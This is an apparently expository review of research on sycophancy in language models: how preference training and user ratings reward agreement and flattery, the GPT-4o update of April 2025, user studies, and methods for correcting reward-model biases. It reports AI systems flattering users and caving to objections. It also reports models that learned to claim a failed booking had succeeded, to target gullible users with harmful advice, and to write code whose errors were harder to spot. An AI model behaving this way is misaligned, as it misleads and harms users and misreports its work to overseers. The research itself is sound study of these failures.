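Deference to a better-informed user is the hardest case, because a user's objection is evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose users object to 20% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. An answer that was 95% likely to be right is still 86% likely to be right after an objection, so the model should keep it. An answer that was 70% likely to be right falls to 44%, so the model should reconsider it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested whether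 models make this distinction. When the objection named an alternative answer, most models with training beyond pretraining gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, whereas a model that deferred sensibly would give up the loosely held ones more often.

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) counted five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticised the field for not checking whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Percentages from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

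### Four kinds of sycophancy in five assistants

The founding study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which came mostly from Anthropic. The researchers tested two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in four ways.

| Kind | What the user does | What the assistants did |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Asks for comments on a poem, argument or solution and mentions liking or disliking it | Made their comments more positive or more negative to match |
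| "Are you sure?" | Challenges the first answer | Changed between 32% (GPT-4) and 86% (Claude 1.3) of their answers |
| Answer | Tentatively suggests a wrong answer | Lost up to 27% in accuracy (Llama 2) |
| Mimicry | Attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet | Often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet |

When challenged, the assistants changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This is partly because a model that is usually right has more right answers to change. But accuracy also fell overall, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

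These assistants had all learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined whether human judges had rewarded agreement. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and an authoritative tone. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of these features. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the judges' choices on pairs not used to fit it, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

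With other features held equal, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the judges' choices, though an authoritative tone sometimes predicted them better. Judges also tended to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so even the strongest preference was roughly 56 to 44. Under the formula for the best policy, a preference of that size multiplies the odds of an attribute by 1.3 when β is 1 and by 11 when β is 0.1.

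The estimated preference for agreement may be too high. GPT-4 assessed truthfulness without looking anything up, so its labels contain errors. Because users are often right, some of the judges' preference for truth could therefore be counted as a preference for agreement.

### Persuasive answers to 266 misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference for agreement directly, using 266 misconceptions sorted into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. One of the hardest was the claim that every non-constant polynomial has at least one real root. For each misconception, they compared an answer that agreed with the user to a bare correction and to a correction with an explanation.

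The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

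The missing explanations probably contributed as much to the 95% figure as agreement did. The sycophantic answers also had an advantage, because the researchers sampled 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They did this to imitate a highly capable sycophant, so the rates do not describe ordinary pairs of answers. The crowdworkers were also judging answers to other people's misconceptions, so the experiment measured whether outsiders can recognise a persuasive falsehood, which should be easier than recognising one's own mistake.

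### The kinds that rose and the kinds that fell

Stronger optimisation increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others, which suggests that the reward model did not favour sycophancy in general. Sharma and colleagues first used best-of-N sampling, with up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as N grew. They then reported that feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during the reinforcement learning run that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model. In another run, with a 52-billion-parameter model and a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose while mimicry showed no clear trend.

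The same reward model reduced mimicry in one setting but did not prevent it from rising in another. This is consistent with the covariance formula, in which the outcome depends on the reference policy's answers as well as the reward. The two settings also used different prompts. Feedback sycophancy, the only kind that rose in both reinforcement learning runs, is also the kind where there is no answer key to check the user's view against.

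When the researchers inserted a user's request for honest responses into the reward model's input before it scored an answer, best-of-N consistently selected less sycophantic answers. The reward model could evidently detect some of the sycophancy but normally penalised it too little. In a further test on the hardest misconceptions, the researchers drew 4,096 answers from a model they had told to be sycophantic. The ordinary reward model still selected a sycophantic answer for about 75% of these misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth.

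Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages contributed too. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models from five families. The habit of dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every later checkpoint. Some of these came from the supervised stage, so training on comparisons between answers cannot be the only source. It can still make the habit worse. Blank and colleagues found that DPO made Olmo 3 give in more often.

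### When the person who asked also judges

A user who presses thumbs-up knows what they wanted and whether the answer helped better than a paid annotator, who is usually reading someone else's question. But when the answer is about the user's own plan, poem or opinion, they may also favour it because it agrees with them or praises their work.

A thumbs-up rates a single answer rather than comparing two answers to the same prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, anything that depends only on the prompt cancels between the two answers, but it can still affect a single rating. Suppose cheerful users tend to get cheerful replies and approve of nearly everything. A reward model trained on their ratings may score cheerful replies higher, although the same users would have approved of neutral ones.

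Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why judges might prefer agreement to correction. A judge may favour the more supportive answer without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and think the agreeing answer is true. The second reason should matter most when people judge answers to their own prompts. They therefore conjecture that labels from people who judge answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than labels from independent judges.

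For example, suppose a fifth of people hold some misconception. They choose an answer that agrees with it over a correction 80% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time. With independent judges drawn from the general public, the agreeing answer wins 40% of comparisons, and training with β at 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.67. If the people who stated the misconception do the judging, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons and training multiplies the odds by 4, even though the public's beliefs are the same.

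Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, but the results of Sharma and colleagues are loosely consistent with it. The crowdworkers behind hh-rlhf chose between answers in conversations they had held themselves, and their choices favoured agreement. The independent crowdworkers in the misconception experiment mostly preferred corrections. However, the two datasets differ in nearly everything else, including how often the user was wrong. A proper test would show the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to outsiders, and it seems cheap enough to be worth running.

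### Simulated users who can be manipulated

Training on users' own ratings creates another problem, because the model has information about the person who will rate its answer. When the annotator is unknown, training rewards only tactics that work on the average annotator. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model can distinguish between its raters.

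The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations, and the researchers trained the model with KTO, using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users who were tempted to do something harmful asked for emotional support, and the model learned to encourage them to do it.

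The researchers then made only 2% of the support-seeking users exploitable and gave the model a note about each user's history and character. The model learned to behave harmfully with the 2% and well with the other 98%. In one example, a man writes that he shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. When the note described him as independent, the model suggested looking for the causes of his anger. With a note describing him as gullible, it blamed his family and staff and told him to assert his dominance.

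This is unsurprising because, by the formula, the best policy maximises reward separately for each prompt, and the note is part of the prompt. Once the model can tell the two groups of users apart, honest ratings from 98% of users do not protect the other 2%.

Average scores on standard tests also did not reveal the problem. On a test of answer sycophancy, the model that targeted 2% of users scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after. When all users were exploitable, mixing in safety data lowered the score to 0.06 but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model then stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

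All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them exploitable. A note that calls someone gullible is also a much clearer cue than most chat histories provide. In follow-up experiments where half the users were exploitable, subtler cues led to similar targeting, though sometimes with more mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model to identify and exploit a small group of users, but it does not measure how many real users would reward such behaviour.

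### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI described it in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

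A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward is 0.3 points lower for agreeing with a mistaken user than for correcting them, while the reward from user ratings is 0.5 points higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the total is still 0.14 points lower for agreement. Raising their share to 50%, with both rewards unchanged, makes it 0.10 points higher. With β at 0.1, the 20% mixture would cut the odds of agreement to a quarter of their earlier value, and the 50% mixture would multiply them by 2.7.

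Before release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style, and none specifically flagged sycophancy. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to release the update based on the positive results, despite the testers' impressions.

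The A/B test was a poor safeguard here. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users rate flattering answers more highly, a model trained on their ratings should also do well on a test that uses the same kind of ratings.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to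 let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

The published evidence from this episode does not prove that training on user ratings causes sycophancy, though people often cite it as proof. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report what happened when it removed the thumbs signal alone. It said that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It published no reward weights, no sycophancy rates from before and after the update, and no figures from the A/B test. Users may have liked the update for its memory or its fresher information. The accounts also contain no measure of accuracy, so they cannot show whether factual answers got worse. They do show that a developer with a large testing programme released a noticeably sycophantic model while its main measures, including users' approval, looked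 favourable.

### Whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots

Experiments since then have measured users' approval directly. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version affirmed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other was less sycophantic. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In a preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), its rated quality was 9% higher.

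In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

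More sycophancy does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured its behaviour and people's reactions. The table shows how often three of the versions agreed with a user's stated view in a survey about language research, and how accurately they answered factual questions when a user kept pressing for another answer.

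| Instruction to the model | Agreed with the user | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Agree even against the facts | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 other people then each used one version, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary model. But they rated the extremely sycophantic version and a milder one no higher than the ordinary model. With only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could easily have missed small differences. People may also have rated the accuracy-first version lower because it was blunt, although it was instructed to remain respectful. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

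Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people making choices such as how to invest money or whether to support a policy. Participants stated which way they were leaning and then, in most cases, consulted a chatbot. The ordinary version was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and a version instructed to be sycophantic was 59 points more likely. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, but the differences were tiny, at 0.07 and 0.03 points on the rating scales.

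These results are consistent with each other if approval rises with agreement up to about the level of today's chatbots and then levels off. Training on user ratings would then make a blunt model more agreeable, up to about that level but not far past it. The GPT-4o update does not fit this explanation well, since users seemed to like a model that was more sycophantic than the one before it. Average approval can also hide differences between users, and simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that a small group of users could be enough to teach a model harmful behaviour.

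Conlon and Schwardmann also found less harm than most experts expected. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% predicted that sycophantic advice would drive people with opposite leanings further apart. The ordinary chatbot instead brought these people's choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it still gave them useful information. This effect almost disappeared with the more sycophantic version. Cheng and colleagues' findings look more worrying partly because their study compared two chatbots, while Conlon and Schwardmann also had a group without one. The topics differ too, and a chatbot asked about a quarrel has only the user's account of what happened.

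### How current models measure

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The readers' judgements are independent of the poster, though they are not objective truth.

The broadest survey of newer models is by Conlon and Schwardmann, who sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers sent each task twice, with opposite leanings, so stronger arguments on one side cannot explain the result. On tasks that depend on personal taste, some of the extra support may be reasonable, because the leaning shows what the user wants.

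The survey found no significant trend in this measure since 2024. Companies have therefore not been making their models steadily more sycophantic, but the models still tend towards sycophancy after two years of attention to the problem. The survey covers only a model's first reply, before the user can object.

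## What happens when one attribute is corrected

If a reward for length makes a model wordy, removing that reward should shorten its answers without making them worse. Trying to correct an attribute therefore also tests whether the reward caused it. Developers can usually weaken the attribute they target. They check less often whether the answers stayed good and whether another attribute grew, and some experiments that did check found both problems.

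### Ties that differ only in the attribute

A *tie* is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in a superficial attribute. The developer labels each of the two as the winner half the time, so the pair teaches the model that the attribute does not matter. If the implicit rewards of the two answers differ by $m$, the average loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big].$$

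The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the score gap $m$ is zero, and rises to 1.13 when the gap is 2. Training pushes the gap towards zero with a strength proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie has no effect if its two answers already have equal scores.

Many randomly chosen ties are therefore nearly useless. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues pick out the useful ones. They first train a model with DPO on the ordinary pairs. Then they copy each chosen answer, change the copy's superficial attributes, and pair it with the original as a tie. They keep the ties where the trained model's implicit reward differs most between the two versions. Finally, they go back to the untrained model and train it on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

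Some ties make a model rely more on superficial attributes, because reducing the gap on one combination of attributes can widen it on others. A more compute-intensive selection method estimates each tie's effect from the model's gradients. In a log-linear simulation, it correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 99.8% of ties. Selecting by the size of the gap alone worked about as well in most of the experiments.

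The main test with a language model was a version of the earlier hotel task. It again included misleading details, and the researchers reversed the correlation between those details and quality in the test pairs. A model with 1 billion parameters chose the better hotel 92.1% of the time after training with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% after training with 500 random ones. Even 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. In a second task, the misleading attribute was the number of emojis in an answer, and accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones.

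The ties contained no information about which hotel was better, so reliance on the misleading details must have caused many of the errors. However, the researchers could swap those details without affecting anything else, which is harder to do in ordinary text. When GPT-4o edited text for Reber and colleagues, it also fixed typos that it was supposed to leave alone. If the longer answer in a supposed tie also contains useful information, the random labels teach the model to ignore that information. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties and how many to use.

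When judges themselves favour the attribute, adding ties weakens the preference but does not remove it. If judges choose lists 55% of the time and the developer adds one tie for every such comparison, lists win 52.5% of the combined pairs, and the score difference falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

### Hiding the attribute from the reward model

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, change how the reward model represents the training pairs without changing the pairs themselves. Their method, DIR, adds a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal activations for a pair of answers to predict the attribute, for example whether the chosen answer is the longer one. Training alternates between improving the classifier and training the reward model to predict the judges' choices while making the attribute harder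 for the classifier to predict.

Let $h_i$ be the activations for pair $i$, $b_i$ the correct label, and $q$ the probability that the classifier assigns to a label. The reward model's loss includes a penalty proportional to

$$\text{average of } \log q(b_i \mid h_i) \;-\; \text{average of } \log q(b_j \mid h_i),$$

where the second average also uses the labels $b_j$ of all the other pairs. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in half the pairs. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 80% produces a penalty of 0.69. If the activations reveal nothing about length, the classifier can only answer 50%, and the penalty is zero. With a good classifier, this quantity is an upper bound on the *mutual information* between the activations and the attribute, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It also captures relationships that a simple correlation would miss.

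DIR worked well on formatting. Li and colleagues planted pairs that favoured bold text and lists, much as Zhang and colleagues had done. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%, while the DIR model preferred each in close to 50%. The DIR model also scored better on three of the four parts of RewardBench. Deleting the planted pairs also removed the preference, but scores fell on all four parts. The drop is surprising because the planted pairs made up only about 2% of the data, and it suggests that these scores vary considerably between training runs.

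The correlation between reward and length fell only slightly, from 0.533 to 0.468, although zero would be the wrong target if longer answers are often better. After PPO with the DIR reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote answers averaging 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the original model. Its average accuracy on nine tests rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, compared with 63.3% when trained with an ordinary reward model. A single trivia test accounted for three quarters of the gain over the original model.

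Correcting two attributes at once weakened each correction. Li and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right" more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, then tested reward models on pairs where only the worse answer contained it. Accuracy was 82.6% without correction, 88.6% when they corrected for the phrase alone, and 84.4% when they corrected for length as well.

### The smallest penalty on agreement

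A developer can also keep the reward model as it is and subtract a penalty from its scores during training. Shapira and colleagues calculate how large the penalty has to be to stop agreement with false beliefs from rising. Since ideal RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, the ratio of the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, a penalty of

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

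on every agreeing answer cancels the increase exactly. If agreement is already falling, the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the result of training as little as possible: of all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, it produces the one with the smallest KL divergence from the uncorrected result.

The average reward can be a poor guide to the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, where a few agreeing answers were absurd, agreeing answers had a slightly lower average reward than the others, which suggests that no penalty is needed. The formula nevertheless gives a penalty of 0.34 when β is 1 and 0.44 when β is 0.1.

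A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average. Both versions require a program that detects agreement and a developer who knows which prompts contain a false belief. Agreement is often implicit or takes the form of an omission, and the policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

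Suppose agreeing answers make up 30% of the reference policy's output and earn a bonus of 0.20, and β is 0.1. With a perfect detector, a penalty of 0.20 keeps agreement at 30%. If the detector misses a fifth of agreeing answers, agreement rises to 49%, and nearly two thirds of it is the kind the detector misses. A larger penalty lowers the total, but even an infinite one, which eliminates all detectable agreement, leaves it at 39%.

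Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N select less sycophantic answers. The penalty also does not reduce sycophancy that the reference policy already has.

### Estimating each annotator's bias

Some annotators like lists more than others do. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a number $b_k$ to the DPO loss for how much annotator $k$ favours an attribute:

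$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + b_k(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 for one without it. The term works like the length term of Park and colleagues, except that training estimates $b_k$ and the developer doesn't have to set it. If an annotator who likes lists chooses an answer with a list, the bias explains part of the choice and the policy changes less. If the same annotator chooses the answer without a list, the policy changes more.

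Annotators' choices cannot determine how much of a shared preference is bias. Suppose one annotator's choices show log-odds of 0.5 in favour of lists and another's show −0.1. Lists might be worth nothing, with biases of 0.5 and −0.1, or worth 0.2, with biases of 0.3 and −0.3. Both accounts predict the same choices. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if enough comparisons link the annotators, the data determine the differences between their biases but not the average bias. The developer therefore has to decide how much of the average preference to treat as bias. In the experiments, training put most of it into the bias terms, which kept the attribute closer to its frequency under the reference policy. A developer can also set a target frequency for the attribute.

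One experiment used answers with added signatures and 60 simulated annotators who, on average, favoured certain names. In a model with half a billion parameters, ordinary DPO raised the probability of signing with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96, while the corrected version raised it only to 0.55. Across two models and two attributes of the names, the correction removed 81 to 95% of the shift. With the signatures stripped, a reward model scored the corrected version's answers about as highly as those from ordinary DPO, as expected if the annotators' bias caused the shift and was unrelated to quality.

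The second experiment used judgments from 227 real annotators. Ordinary DPO lengthened the small model's average answer from 289 tokens to 385, and the correction removed about half of the increase. Annotators favoured answers with Markdown formatting about as strongly as longer ones (log-odds of 0.98 and 0.99 respectively), but DPO raised the share of formatted answers by only 3.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. How strongly an attribute predicts annotators' choices is therefore a poor guide to how much DPO will increase it.

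Ferrara and colleagues also tried Park and colleagues' length term on this data. At the published strength, the average answer fell to 138 tokens and the share with Markdown rose to 70%, from 62% under ordinary DPO. A much weaker setting kept most of the answers' length, but the implicit reward was now higher for the shorter answer.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues looked for such side effects in RLHF. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each version with four random seeds.

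| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The experiment detected no change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions or in how often the model gave in to users. Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, because the correction weakened one superficial attribute and another grew. They point out that hedges add words and that reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, so a length penalty strengthens the incentive to drop hedges.

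Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while stated confidence rose by only 4, and the experiment does not show that the higher confidence caused the fall. The shorter answers may have left out recall or reasoning that helps the model produce the right fact. The multiple-choice score did not change, which suggests that the model retained much of the knowledge.

It is also unclear whether this reward model needed a length penalty. Fein and colleagues tested three reward models from the same family, and all three already penalised wordy solutions in school mathematics. Lamparth and colleagues set the size of the penalty by hand instead of measuring how strongly the reward model favoured length. The damage could therefore have come from penalising length too heavily, and a correction based on such a measurement might have done less harm.

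Li and colleagues also tested a fixed length penalty, using PPO and two larger models, which provides a partial check. Compared with training on an ordinary reward model, the penalty lowered average accuracy from 63.3% to 61.4% in one model and from 56.9% to 56.5% in the other. On the same trivia test, accuracy fell by 1.8 and 4.5 points. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell by 7 points in one model and rose by 2 in the other, while reading comprehension improved in both. A crude length penalty thus seems to risk lowering accuracy, but a drop of 15 points may be unusual. Shorter answers need not be worse, since average accuracy rose when DIR shortened them.

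### Why a fixed set of test answers can miss the shift

Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers, often written by other models. They confirm that the corrected reward no longer rises with length and that better answers still score higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these results cannot show what will happen in training.

A version of their example with two superficial attributes explains why. Suppose length and confidence follow normal curves in the reference policy's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds 0.2 for each standard deviation of length and 0.2 for each standard deviation of confidence, and β is 0.2. Let $c_k$ be the reward for attribute $k$ and $\rho_{jk}$ the correlation between attributes $j$ and $k$, which is 1 when they are the same attribute. Ideal training then shifts the average of attribute $j$ by

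$$\frac{1}{\beta} \sum_k \rho_{jk}\, c_k.$$

Suppose confident answers tend to be short, with a correlation of −0.5 between confidence and length. Before the correction, training raises average confidence by (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.2, or 0.5 standard deviations. Removing the reward for length increases this shift to 0.2/0.2, or 1.0, although the reward for confidence is unchanged, because the reward for length had also favoured hedged answers, which tend to be long. Average length falls from 0.5 standard deviations above the reference policy's average to 0.5 below it, because training still rewards confidence and confident answers tend to be short.

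If confident answers were usually long, the same correction would make the model less confident. The outcome depends on which attributes are correlated in the reference policy's own answers, which a test on other models' answers does not measure. The next table applies the formula to four reference policies, with true quality as a third feature that the correction does not target. Changes are in standard deviations.

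| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome of removing the reward for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Better answers, but more overconfident |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

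All four rows have the same reward model, correction and test answers, so any score computed from these is the same in every row, even if it also uses the exact quality of each test answer.

The proof relies on test answers that don't come from the reference policy. A developer who tested on the reference policy's own answers could measure the correlations in the table and predict the direction of the change. The prediction would be unreliable under strong optimisation, because the result then depends on high-scoring answers that are too rare to appear in a modest sample.

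A correction can change the scale of the rewards, and therefore the strength of the optimisation. Tests that only count how often the better answer scores higher also fail to detect this change.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend applying the corrected reward through best-of-N or a short training run and comparing the results with those from the uncorrected reward. They say the developer should measure correctness and at least length, confidence and sycophancy, report the scale of the rewards, and repeat the test with a second reference policy from a different model family. They prove that measuring quality and the other attributes on the trained policies is enough to distinguish the four outcomes, but the result is modest because they define the outcomes by those same quantities. The test can still miss growth in an attribute that the developer doesn't measure.

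### Published corrections under these measurements

Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published method, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, by applying it to five reward models. The method fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. On a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so by this measure the correction appears nearly complete.

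That figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas training compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four leading reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On school mathematics, all five reward models favoured longer answers. With best-of-N, win rates on the general instructions fell in two cases and rose in two, and mathematics accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case. Fein and colleagues' editing of activations worked better and improved true quality for four of the five reward models.

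Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. In five of them, counting the two methods the team re-tested, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve measured the optimised answers and found an improvement, but did not report the other attributes needed to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of optimised answers. None of the 30 works measured the confidence of the resulting policy.

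So none of the 30 provides enough evidence of a clean correction, but this does not mean that the corrections failed. Twelve improved their answers, which may matter more to a user than a small rise in some other attribute. The standard is also hard to meet, because it requires a complete list of superficial attributes, and no developer can be sure of having one.

How often substitution happens is still unknown. Lamparth and colleagues found that, in eight language models, replies endorsing a user's bad behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than other replies. The formula above therefore predicts that a length penalty would increase such endorsement. Sycophancy did not measurably rise in their own training experiment, but that experiment tested a different kind of sycophancy, whether the model gave in when challenged.

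### Correcting the judgments

All of these methods require the developer to name the attribute first. When Ferrara and colleagues corrected only one of the two attributes they had planted in the signatures, the other stayed in the policy, and even the named one was only partly removed. Better judgments can remove a bias that nobody has named. The shopping assistant of Liang and colleagues stopped gaining from false claims once customers rated it after learning how their purchases had turned out, and the researchers did not have to build a detector for false claims.

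Better-informed judges can also show how much of a shared preference is bias, which Ferrara and colleagues proved cannot be determined from the choices alone. The researchers suggest estimating the bias from a small set of judgments by annotators known to be unbiased. If ordinary judges choose lists 55% of the time and unbiased judges choose them 50% of the time, the whole lean is bias. If the unbiased judges choose lists 53% of the time, the real value of lists accounts for 0.12 of the 0.20 score difference and bias accounts for the rest. The set cannot be very small, since bringing the margin of error down to five percentage points takes about 400 comparisons. The method also requires deciding which judges count as unbiased.

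Checkable rewards avoid the judges' preference for a confident tone, provided the check is complete. When Wen and colleagues trained a programming model with a reward based on two easy tests, it learned to write faulty code whose errors were harder to spot. Shapira and colleagues treat any bias in a checkable reward as a mistake in how the developer specified the task, which the developer can at least find and fix. But many requests, such as explaining to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, have no such check.

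Written criteria for a judge can cover some of these requests by placing accuracy above agreement. There is some evidence that this helps. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for honesty to the reward model's input, best-of-N sampling selected less sycophantic answers. But the judge still has to apply the criteria, and AI judges have biases of their own, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

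Shapira and colleagues think it is often infeasible to remove human bias at the source, so they propose a penalty. The two approaches are compatible, because better judgments reduce the size of the penalty a developer needs. Nobody has yet compared them on the same model with the measurements that Lamparth and colleagues recommend. New judges or criteria can also change other attributes unintentionally, so a developer who adopts them should check the trained policy just as carefully.
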